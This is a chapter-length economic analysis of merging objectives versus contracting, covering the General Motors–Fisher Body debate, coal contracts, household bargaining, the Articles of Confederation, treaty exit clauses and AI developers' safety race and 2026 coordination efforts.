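Companies and couples have far more at stake than people in a laboratory, but no experimenter assigns some to sign contracts and others to merge. Economists have to draw inferences from what the parties chose and how they behaved afterward. This leaves a lot of room for disagreement, even about a merger as well documented as General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body.

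### General Motors and Fisher Body

Fisher Body made closed car bodies at a time when most cars were open. In 1919, General Motors (GM) bought 60% of the company for $27.6 million and signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. The price was Fisher's costs, excluding interest on capital, plus 17.6%, but it could not exceed what other customers paid for similar bodies. In 1926, GM bought the other 40% and made Fisher one of its divisions.

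Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) used this history to illustrate hold-up. Fisher had to buy equipment that fitted only GM's cars, and GM's promise not to buy elsewhere protected that investment. But the promise also left GM dependent on Fisher. Demand for closed bodies then grew rapidly. GM thought it was paying too much, and Fisher refused to build plants next to GM's. By 1924, according to Klein and colleagues, GM found the arrangement intolerable and began negotiating to buy the rest of Fisher.

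Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, added that Fisher had used too much labor and too little machinery. The price formula encouraged this, because Fisher earned a 17.6% markup on wages but had to pay for machines itself. Suppose a machine costs 100 a year and would save 110 in wages. If Fisher bought it, GM would save 129, which is the wages plus the markup. Fisher would lose 119, which is the 100 for the machine plus about 19 in lost markup. Fisher therefore wouldn't buy the machine, even though the two companies together would gain 10. The markup would also earn Fisher $1.76 on every $10 of unnecessary shipping.

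#### Three challenges and a reply

In April 2000, the *Journal of Law and Economics* published three papers that rejected this account, together with a reply from Klein.

Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found that Fisher had generally built its plants close to GM's. He found no evidence that Fisher used wasteful methods, which would also have hurt its business with other carmakers. The Fisher brothers held senior positions at GM, and one of them became head of Cadillac in 1925. Coase thought it ludicrous that they would have cheated GM, or that GM would have promoted them if they had. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, also say the two companies trusted each other before the merger.

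Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argues that GM mainly wanted to keep the Fisher brothers, who understood closed bodies much better than anyone at GM. Their employment contracts expired in October 1924, and GM persuaded them to stay by giving them a share in its stock incentive plan. By 1925, GM also wanted to design bodies and chassis together, and to stop Fisher Body from working for rivals such as Chrysler.

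In *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) replied with a narrower version of the story. He accepted that the contract had worked well until 1924, and that 12 of the 14 body plants Fisher added by then were near GM's. The trouble came in 1925 and 1926, when Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled. GM wanted a body plant beside its Buick factory in Flint, Michigan, but Fisher insisted on continuing to make Buick bodies in Detroit, 57 miles away. Alfred Sloan, then GM's president, later testified that Fisher's unwillingness to invest in such plants had handicapped GM, and that buying the rest of Fisher's shares was "a must."

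The two sides agree that this dispute happened, but disagree about what it meant:

| Question | Klein | His critics |
|---|---|---|
| Did Fisher still charge cost plus 17.6% in 1925? | Yes | Freeland: GM may have ended this in 1924 |
| Could GM overrule Fisher after 1924? | No, despite owning 60% | Freeland: yes, by voting its shares |
| Could the brothers gain at GM's expense? | Yes, because they owned much more of Fisher than of GM | Freeland: hardly, because their pay now depended on GM's results |
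| Why did Fisher resist the Flint plant? | To improve its bargaining position | Coase and Freeland: it had other customers to supply from Detroit |

A letter that Fisher's directors sent to shareholders in May 1926 shows that the 1919 contract was still in force. This supports Klein, but the letter doesn't mention the price formula. Sloan did blame the formula, though he was testifying more than 25 years later.

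Klein has the better argument about the brothers' incentives. They owned about 20% of Fisher and less than 2% of GM, so every $100 that moved from GM to Fisher brought them about $20 and cost them less than $2. But GM owned 60% of Fisher, so it recovered $60 of every $100 it overpaid, at least on paper. High prices therefore hurt GM less than they would have hurt an ordinary customer. Money spent on unnecessary shipping, however, left both companies.

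Klein also changed his mind about when the hold-up happened. *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007) quotes a later paper in which he dates it to 1922, but in his earlier reply he had said that the contract was working well that year. Because he kept his theory despite such a large change to the facts, his opponents could reasonably ask what evidence would count against it.

#### What the case still supports

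Fisher had a good reason to refuse the Flint plant even if it wasn't trying to exploit GM. A plant in Flint would have been useful mainly to GM, which could have demanded lower prices once the supply contract ended in 1929. Klein acknowledges this risk, although he doubts that GM planned to exploit it. So Fisher may have been protecting itself from the same danger that, in the earlier hold-up example, stopped the supplier from investing.

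On either interpretation, the contract settled who would supply the bodies and how to set the price, but not where to build the plants or who would pay for them. The merger gave GM the power to decide. The Flint plant opened in November 1926, and the Detroit plant closed the following year. This is good evidence that ownership can fill a gap in a contract quickly.

The case doesn't show that GM needed to merge with Fisher to fill the gap. GM had financed at least three of Fisher's earlier plants, and could have offered to pay for this one and extend the contract beyond 1929. Coase gives the example of A. O. Smith, which made car frames with automated equipment, much of it suited only to GM's cars. It worked harmoniously with GM for decades as a separate company.

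The merger also failed to give the brothers GM's goals. They lost their fortunes in the Depression, and in 1934, after eight years of common ownership, they threatened to leave together unless they received options to buy GM stock. Few other people at GM understood the body business, because the brothers had deliberately kept it separate. Senior executives at GM and its main shareholder, the chemical company Du Pont, gave them options on 100,000 shares, which Klein values at about $1 million. Freeland calls this a hold-up that the merger made possible. Klein replies that if this was a hold-up, the Flint dispute was one too.

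### Coal contracts and television channels

One merger can't show how often companies merge for a particular reason, especially a merger that became famous because economists disagreed about it. According to *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2016), Coase thought few people had taken much interest in Fisher Body until he questioned the hold-up story in 1987.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian, like Williamson, predicted more generally that companies are more likely to merge when their investments are more specialized. Paul Joskow's *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987) tested the related idea that separate companies that fear hold-up should sign longer contracts when their investments depend more on each other, so that they bargain less often after they have invested.

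Joskow studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities, all in force in 1979. Some utilities had built power plants beside a mine, which left the plant with no other cheap source of coal and the mine with no other convenient customer. Other plants bought coal from the eastern United States, which had many mines and several ways to transport the coal. Buyers of western coal were in between, because they had fewer alternatives than eastern buyers and often designed their boilers for coal from a particular source.

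As predicted, contracts for plants beside a mine lasted more than a decade longer than otherwise similar contracts, and contracts were also longer for western coal than for eastern coal and for larger annual quantities. This pattern supports Coase's view that companies can often use a long contract where Klein's theory would predict a merger. It also supports Klein's view that the danger of hold-up is real, since without it the companies would have had less reason to commit for so long.

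The sample has two limitations. First, a survey of contracts in force in one year includes too many long ones. If utilities sign one 1-year contract and one 30-year contract every year, thirty long contracts will be in force for every short one. This exaggerates the average length and could distort the comparison between different kinds of plant. Second, some utilities owned their mines, so they had no contract to include. If the utilities most at risk of hold-up were the most likely to buy a mine, the sample omits the cases that would show where contracts stop working.

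Joskow's data also can't show whether merged companies start acting on a common goal. In *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (2018), Gregory Crawford, Robin Lee, Michael Whinston and Ali Yurukoglu investigated this using American cable and satellite companies, some of which owned regional sports channels. A cable company that cares about its channel's profits should be more willing to carry the channel and should take the channel's income into account when setting prices.

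The researchers built a model of what viewers watch, what they pay and how the companies bargain. They then used the observed decisions to estimate how much weight each part of a merged company gave to the other's profits. The estimate was about 0.8, where 0 means the two parts behaved like separate companies and 1 means they maximized their total profit.

In this report's terms, these companies partially merged their objectives, with α at about 0.8. That would be enough for cooperation in the opening prisoner's dilemma, but not in the version where cooperating helps the other player only slightly more than it hurts the one who cooperates. So a merged company with this weight would make the large improvements but miss some of the small ones.

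The estimate describes how the companies behaved, not what their managers wanted. A manager who cared only about one division would produce the same result if head office usually, but not always, made that manager consider the other. The estimate also depends on the model, so a mistake about how much viewers value a channel, for example, would make the estimated weight wrong too.

### Do couples pool their income?

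Couples combine their affairs more thoroughly than most companies do, and for a long time economists usually assumed that a household had a single utility function. Economists can test this assumption, because a couple with one goal and a fixed weight for each partner's interests should spend a given total income the same way whichever partner receives it.

Suppose a husband receives 90 and a wife receives 30. Under a fixed merged objective, they decide how to spend the total of 120, so moving 10 from his pay to hers does not change how they spend it. If they bargain instead, the extra 10 may improve what she could fall back on if they separated or stopped cooperating, and so increase her share.

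The test is better at ruling out a merged objective than at confirming one. Suppose a couple's income totals 120, and the husband has his own goal but cares enough about his wife to give her money until she has half as much as he does. If she receives 30, he gives her 10, and they end up with 80 and 40. If she receives 40, he gives her nothing, and they end up with the same amounts. The couple passes the test although their goals are only partly merged, and fails it only if her income rises above 40. A couple with different goals would also pass if they had signed a binding agreement to divide their income in fixed shares.

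The difficulty in practice is that partners' incomes differ for reasons that also affect their spending. For example, a woman who earns more may need more clothes for work. Economists therefore look for cases where money moves from one partner to the other for reasons outside the couple's control.

Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) found such a case in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* Until the late 1970s, British parents received a tax allowance for their children, which usually increased the father's take-home pay. Between 1977 and 1979, the government replaced it with child benefit, a cash payment to the mother. By 1980, a mother of two received about £500 a year, or roughly 8% of the average man's earnings.

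Lundberg, Pollak and Wales used national surveys of family spending from before and after the reform. They focused on clothing because the surveys recorded men's, women's and children's clothes separately. After the reform, couples with children spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. One would expect this if mothers had gained influence over spending, and it contradicts a merged objective with fixed weights.

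One objection is that fashions or women's employment might have changed at the same time as the reform. Julie Hotchkiss (2005) compared couples without children, who received no child benefit, and found a similar increase in spending on women's clothing relative to men's. The reform can't explain their increase, so it may not explain all of the increase among parents.

Another objection is that people may spend more on children when the government calls the money child benefit, whoever receives it. This could explain the increase in spending on children's clothing but not on women's. Hotchkiss's result casts doubt only on the increase for women's clothing, so the two objections together might account for both changes.

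Even if the original conclusion is right, couples may not be wasting anything. They might choose a Pareto-optimal way to spend their money after every change in income, giving more weight to whoever brings in more. Economists call this a collective model of the household. The couple maximizes a weighted sum, as with a merged objective, but in effect renegotiates the weights whenever their bargaining power changes.

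An experiment in Kenya suggests that some couples don't share risk efficiently. Jonathan Robinson's *Limited Insurance within the Household* (2012) reports the results of giving small random payments to people in 142 married couples. A couple could have reduced the risk to both partners by agreeing to share the money. But men spent more on themselves when they received a payment, and not when their wives did. If the couples had been sharing these risks efficiently, the men's spending wouldn't have depended on which partner was paid that week.

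### Lost harvests in Burkina Faso

The loss when couples fail to cooperate is easier to measure in harvests than in spending, because outsiders can measure a crop but don't know what each partner wants. In parts of Burkina Faso, husbands and wives farm separate plots, and each controls the crop from their own. Even if they disagree about how to divide the food, both can gain if the household grows more from the same land and labor.

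Suppose a husband and wife have identical plots, and each plot's harvest is the square root of the manure put on it. The husband puts 9 units on his plot and the wife puts 1 unit on hers, so they harvest 3 and 1. With 5 units on each plot, they would harvest about 2.24 each, raising the total from 4 to about 4.47. The husband won't give up 4 units of manure for nothing, but he could agree to do it if his wife gave him 1 unit of her crop afterward. He would then have about 3.24 and she would have about 1.24, so both would gain.

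A couple with a merged objective would spread the manure without this payment, and a couple with separate goals could reach the same result with a binding agreement. Without either, the household loses output it could have produced.

In *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household*, Christopher Udry (1996) looked for this kind of loss in records collected from 150 households in six villages in the early 1980s. He compared plots that different members of the same household had planted with the same crop in the same year, which ruled out differences in weather, prices or household wealth. He also adjusted for each plot's size, soil and position on the slope.

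Women's plots produced roughly 30% less per unit of land than men's because households used more labor on the men's plots and put almost all their fertilizer there. Each additional unit of labor or fertilizer adds less to a harvest, so moving some of both to the women's plots would have increased the household's total output. Udry estimated that households lost about 6% of their output by dividing these resources badly among their plots.

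This is stronger evidence against full cooperation than the child-benefit study, because changing the weights can't explain it. A household that cared only about the husband would still want the larger harvest, since he could take most of it. The loss is modest, though, at 6% of output. If arranging and enforcing a better division of labor and fertilizer would cost more than that, the household was right not to do it.

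The couples may have lacked a way to make the agreement binding. In the example, the husband gives up the manure months before his wife pays him, and he would struggle to enforce her promise if she changed her mind at harvest. A wife could instead rent land to her husband, but she might worry about getting it back.

The most obvious objection is that men may have better land in ways the records don't show. If so, farming it more intensively could be efficient. Udry's adjustments for soil and slope reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

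It's also unclear how widely the result applies. In *Understanding Pareto Inefficient Intrahousehold Allocations* (2005), Richard Akresh used a national survey of Burkina Faso and found the same kind of inefficiency near Udry's villages but couldn't detect it elsewhere. He suggests that rainfall explains the difference, because households share their resources more efficiently after bad weather, when mistakes would do them more harm.

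Harounan Kazianga and Zaki Wahhaj (2013) offer a different interpretation in *Gender, Social Norms, and Household Production in Burkina Faso*. In their data, household heads got higher yields than everyone else, but other men did no better than women. They suggest that custom requires the head to spend the income from some of his plots on things the whole family shares, such as food, so other members have a reason to work on those plots.

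If this is right, the households had partly solved the problem. They had a common interest in one part of the farm and separate interests in the rest, and they worked more on the common part. The result would still be inefficient, because a family with one shared goal would care equally about the harvest from every plot. But the main division would be between common and private crops, and sex would matter mostly because the household head was usually a man.

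### Who chooses to merge

Even with perfect data, comparing those who merge with those who sign contracts can give the wrong answer about which arrangement works better, because people choose the arrangement that suits their circumstances.

Suppose merging costs any two companies 5, because managers have weaker incentives afterward. A contract costs them 2 if their dealings are simple and 10 if their dealings are complicated. Companies with simple dealings therefore sign contracts, and companies with complicated dealings merge. Each merger saves 5, and breaking up the merged companies would double their losses. An observer who saw only that merged companies lose 5 and contracting companies lose 2 would wrongly conclude that merging is the worse arrangement.

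GM bought Fisher Body and kept a contract with A. O. Smith, but the two suppliers made different products, and only Fisher Body had managers GM wanted to keep, the Fisher brothers. Comparing them therefore can't show what would have happened if GM had bought A. O. Smith and left Fisher Body independent.

The bias can also run the other way. Couples who already trust each other may be more likely to put their money into a joint account, so a survey would find that couples with joint accounts argue less about money even if the accounts had no effect. Researchers cannot fix this by adjusting for income, age and length of marriage, because trust is hard to measure and probably affects the choice more than any of these.

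Outside changes provide useful evidence, but they usually affect only part of an arrangement. The British reform changed who received the money but not the marriages themselves, so researchers can use it to test how existing couples made decisions, but not what merging had done for them. Changes in the law come closer to testing the arrangement itself when they alter how firmly an agreement binds.

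One such change came in the 1970s, when many American states began allowing either spouse to end a marriage without the other's consent. In *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital*, Betsey Stevenson (2007) compared newlyweds across states. She found that couples who married under these laws were less likely to support each other through school, have children early in the marriage, or have one spouse specialize in paid work and the other in housework. These investments lose much of their value if the marriage ends. The laws may have changed who married, and whom they married, as well as how couples behaved. But the result fits the hold-up theory, which predicts less of this kind of investment when an agreement becomes easier to leave.

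## Evidence from federations, treaties and AI developers

Companies and couples can take a dispute to court, but no court has the power to enforce its rulings on states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that two states may therefore fight even when they understand each other perfectly and would both prefer a peaceful settlement.

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so there is almost always some settlement that both would prefer. Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won. Each therefore expects 0.4 from war, so both gain from any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Fearon explains why they might still fail to agree on one. Sometimes a state exaggerates its strength to get better terms. In other cases, the two states agree about all the facts,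 but neither can trust the other to keep the bargain. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

### Bargains that states can't keep

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. States are in the same position if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose whoever strikes first wins all the disputed territory 65% of the time, and fighting loses each state the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value. Each state then expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division of the territory can give both of them that much. An even split would still be better for both than a war that they start at the same moment. Repeated interaction doesn't help, because a state that loses to a surprise attack may not survive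 to retaliate.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large and thinks shifts in power cause more wars. Suppose the territory produces a benefit of 1 every year, and both states value each year at 90% of the year before, so owning it forever is worth 10. A has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on. A war costs each side 1.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, A will demand 80% of the territory from next year, because by then B could expect only 2 from a war and would accept the remaining 20%. Even if A gave B everything this year to keep the peace, B would get only about 2.8 in total, so it attacks. A permanent split of 65% for B and 35% for A would have given them 6.5 and 3.5, compared with 6 and 2 from war, but A can't bind itself to ask for so little once it is strong. B attacks to avoid the peace terms it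 would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack.

Powell (2006) warned that the idea of a commitment problem explains little if the inability to commit leads to war in a different way in each case. But the mechanism in the example is specific: one side's bargaining power is about to grow, and nobody can stop it from using that power. The two states could avoid this by forming a federation, but only if A gave up control of its army before growing strong.

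### What the American states owed each other

The Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, committed thirteen American states to pay for a common army and government. Congress decided how much it needed and sent each state a request, called a requisition, for its share. According to Macmillan's *Confederation and Taxation*, a textbook chapter, the shares depended on the value of each state's improved land, and each state's legislature had to raise the money. Congress also asked the states for soldiers.

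The Articles of Confederation directed the states to supply whatever Congress requisitioned, as Ruppert (2015) notes in *Coercive Powers Amendment*. But Congress could not tax and had no practical way to punish a state that didn't pay. In 1781, James Madison and two colleagues proposed letting Congress use force against such states. Congress never adopted the proposal.

Congress asked the states for $8 million for 1782 and had received only about $1.5 million of it by the end of 1783. Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal Cost Sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, argue that rational states would not have shared the costs as the Articles intended. Suppose every dollar spent on the army is worth $3 to the states together, and one state receives a tenth of the benefit. It gets back 30 cents for each dollar it pays, so it does better to let the others pay. A state with enemy troops on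 its own soil might receive half the benefit, or $1.50 for each dollar, and so have a selfish reason to contribute, which could help explain why the states paid anything at all.

People at the time described a slightly different problem. *The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty, 2009) quotes Oliver Ellsworth's observation that states that paid at first stopped when they saw they were bearing the whole burden. *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty, 2009) quotes Edmund Randolph's complaint that every state used the probable failure of the others as an excuse. If Ellsworth was right, some states would have paid their share had they known that the others would too. If the complaint about others was merely an excuse, as Randolph thought, no reassurance would have been enough. An enforcer would have solved the problem in either case.

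Poverty is another possible explanation, because the war had damaged the states' economies. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty, 1999) tested this against the events of 1786 and 1787, when indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms and Congress tried to raise troops. The states could afford a national army but didn't fund one. Massachusetts put down the revolt with a militia paid for largely by Boston merchants.

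*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?* argues that Congress's difficulty in raising money was a benefit of the system. This is a fair objection to judging the Articles only by the share of requisitions paid, because the states are right to refuse if Congress asks for more than a project is worth. But the argument is harder to defend in the case of Shays' Rebellion, an armed revolt that threatened all the states because it could spread.

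### What the Constitution changed

The states could not easily fix their agreement, because amending the Articles required all thirteen to consent. Congress twice asked for the power to collect a 5% duty on imports. Rhode Island's refusal blocked the first request, and New York's conditions blocked the second.

The Constitution, drafted in 1787, took effect once nine states had ratified it, and it bound only the states that ratified. As in the earlier three-player contract, a state might have gained by staying out while the others went ahead, but the new government could penalize it for doing so. Rhode Island had still not ratified in 1790, when the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. The state ratified within two weeks.

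The most important change was that the federal government no longer depended on state legislatures for money. It could tax people directly, so a state could no longer defeat a tax just by doing nothing. Most early federal revenue came from duties that customs officers collected from importers. The federal government also had its own courts. When farmers in western Pennsylvania violently resisted a tax on whiskey in 1794, President Washington raised almost 13,000 militiamen to enforce it.

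The Constitution moved enforcement to the federal government without giving the states the same aims. The Journal of the American Revolution's *The Annapolis Convention of 1786* (2019) recounts Madison's earlier worry that states were making their own trade deals with foreign powers while penalizing one another. Historians have since questioned how serious the tariffs between states were. The Constitution prohibited most of these deals and penalties, but the states' interests still differed over trade, debts and, above all, slavery.

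However, the Constitution did more than enforce the states' agreement under the Articles to pay for common purposes. It also let a joint decision-maker choose new purposes by majority vote, and states that lost the vote had to comply. The drafters therefore had to decide how much weight each state would have. They gave every state two senators and divided House seats by population, counting three-fifths of the enslaved people, who could not vote.

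These weights have been very hard to change. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790, while California now has almost 70 times as many as Wyoming. Every state still has two senators, and under the Constitution, a state can't lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The Senate's weights, like the fixed weights in a merged objective, have stayed the same while the states' relative populations changed.

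The comparison between the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because the economy was also recovering from the war and trade was growing. A better-run version of the old system would have raised some of the new government's revenue. But the new government could collect import duties at the port without thirteen legislatures having to act, which removed the failure that Ellsworth and Randolph had described.

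### The cost of leaving

An agreement without an enforcer can last if neither side gains by leaving. In 1817, after fighting a war partly on the Great Lakes, Britain and the United States agreed to keep no more than a few small warships there. Under the Rush–Bagot agreement, either side could leave on six months' notice. The United States gave notice in 1864, after Confederate agents launched raids from Canada, but withdrew the notice the next year. The agreement is still in force, though the two sides have sometimes stretched its terms. During the Second World War, the United States and Canada agreed by letter to let each other build warships on the lakes.

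The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, between the United States and the Soviet Union, also allowed either party to leave on six months' notice. It limited defenses against long-range missiles because each side feared that the other might attack if it could shield itself from retaliation. The United States gave notice in December 2001 because it wanted to build defenses against countries such as North Korea. Russia objected but couldn't prevent the withdrawal. When the treaty lapsed in June 2002, Russia abandoned another arms agreement, START II, which would have banned its land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

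The exit clauses were almost the same, so they can't explain why only one agreement lasted. Warships on a lake are easy to see and slow to build, so a country that started an arms race there could expect its neighbor to match it. By 2001, the United States thought missile defenses would be useful mainly against countries that had never signed the treaty, and it was much stronger than Russia. A side payment might have kept the United States in the treaty, but Russia had little to offer.

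Leaving a union is usually harder because members have to divide what they own together. Czechoslovakia managed it with unusually little difficulty. Its Czech and Slovak leaders negotiated a separation in 1992, which took effect at the end of that year. Each republic kept the federal buildings and land on its territory, and they divided most other federal property two to one, roughly in line with population. The two governments had planned to keep a common currency for at least six months, but it lasted less than six weeks. Slovaks doubted that the governments would keep this promise and expected their half of the currency to lose value, so they moved money into Czech banks, which made the promise harder to keep.

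Eleven American states tried to leave their union in 1860 and 1861, and the resulting war killed at least 620,000 soldiers. The Constitution had no procedure for leaving. The seceding slave states arguably faced a commitment problem like B's. They expected to lose influence as more free states joined, and no promise about slavery could bind a larger free majority in the future. In March 1861, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery in the states, but this didn't bring back the states that had already left.

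Making exit difficult therefore protects members from a partner who would take the benefits and leave, but it can also trap them in an arrangement they have come to fear. These four cases can't show how often either happens, partly because states are likely to insist on an exit clause when they expect to need one.

### A model of the race to build AI

Companies developing advanced AI face a similar problem, because a company that takes more precautions may fall behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

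A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the reverse of partial merging, since a team that values a rival's success at α times its own has an enmity of 1 − α.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If there are *n* equally careful teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε has two things to compare:

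- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing to a team that is just as careful.
- Its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n* on average.

These balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 0.5.

The teams can reach this point through a series of small cuts. If both start with full safety, each has an expected utility of 0.5. A team does best against a fully safe rival by cutting its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected utility to 0.54. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, and so on toward a safety level of 0.5, where each team's expected utility is only 0.25. A binding agreement to stay fully safe would double this, and a penalty of just 0.05 would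 deter cheating. But somebody would have to measure a team's safety accurately enough to notice the first cut.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to show the chance of disaster for different numbers of teams and levels of enmity, with μ equal to 1. It covers the cases where no team knows any team's capability, where each team knows only its own, and where every team knows them all.

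| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous in most of these cases, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. But sharing information can help teams that are on good terms. At an enmity of 0.1, a team that knows only its own capability still cuts back on safety, because a fully careful team could lose to one that is less capable and less careful. A leader that can see how far ahead it is can usually be careful without losing the race. Goodwill between teams therefore reduces the danger much more when they can also see each other's progress.

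Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. A merger also reduces the number of teams, which usually makes the race safer. But having fewer teams can be more dangerous when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

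The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and every team knows exactly how much danger each cut in safety creates. Real developers disagree widely about how dangerous such cuts are, and a developer that thinks the danger is small will cut more.

The race could also lead states that aren't winning it to start a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before advanced AI arrives and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of preemptive war. A state that expects AI to make its rival much stronger is in B's position. It may prefer to attack while it still can, even if the rival sincerely promises to share the benefits.

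### One system or several

Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that even if several developers each build a powerful AI that does what its developer wants, these systems could still bargain badly with each other, with catastrophic results. He thinks developers can't safely leave the systems to solve this problem themselves. Developers can instead build separate systems that are compatible enough to avoid damaging conflict, or build a single joint system.

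Torges thinks that a joint system seems better for the world, but that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones. Possible reasons are that a developer in a joint project has to share what it knows, agree to how much weight its own aims get, and give up most of its ability to leave. Making separate systems compatible requires less. In the earlier game of insisting and yielding, two players who had committed to different ideas of fairness both got nothing. Two developers could prevent this by agreeing on one rule, such as a fair coin toss, and building it into both systems. Each would still have to check that the other had done so and hadn't changed its system afterward.

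Proposals for a joint international project usually take an existing institution as their model. Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states own together. The comparison is weakest when a member leaves, because a member of an AI project could learn how to build the system and then use that knowledge to race against its former partners. A country that leaves CERN takes nothing that others don't already have, since CERN publishes its results.

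In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organization in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Its members would have to enforce a ban on everyone else, including each other, so this merger would need a binding agreement to protect it.

Another model is Intelsat, an organization founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members' votes depended on how much they had invested, and the United States began with 61% of the votes. Such an arrangement could persuade a leading country to join a project that it would refuse to enter on equal terms. But it would give the other members little protection if the leader's aims differed from theirs.

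Governments have failed to reach a similar agreement before. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own atomic bombs once that system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections later. Each side asked the other to give up its advantage before knowing whether the agreement would hold, and the talks failed.

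As with General Motors and Fisher Body, joint ownership wouldn't by itself merge the members' objectives. The members would still have to agree on what the AI should do and who could correct it later.

### What AI developers have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It suggests that OpenAI might typically start assisting another project if that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

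In the race model, a promise like this would make everyone safer if the leader believed it, because the leader would have one fewer rival to fear. But the promise is an incomplete contract, because the charter leaves the details to later agreements. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival shared its values, and no other party could enforce the promise.

Anthropic, another leading AI developer, committed in its safety policy to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

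The race model shows why pausing alone is unattractive. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and both choose a safety of 0.5. If one team switches to full safety and the other doesn't respond, the safer team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. A team that knows it has a large lead can be careful with much less risk of losing, so the new condition makes strategic sense. But it also makes the promise weakest when the race is closest, which is when teams are most likely to cut precautions.

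Employees and executives then began to ask for a way to slow down together. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. The next month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown. It describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

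Competition law is an obstacle here, because rivals who agree to restrict output may be breaking it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the companies worry about this, and that Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. An article in Lawfare suggests that the authorities could promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research before condemning it. That would reduce the legal risk of talks, but the companies would still need someone to enforce any agreement.

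### Attempts to coordinate the pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that outsiders could check whether the companies were keeping their commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did.

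*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Arranging it was much harder, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

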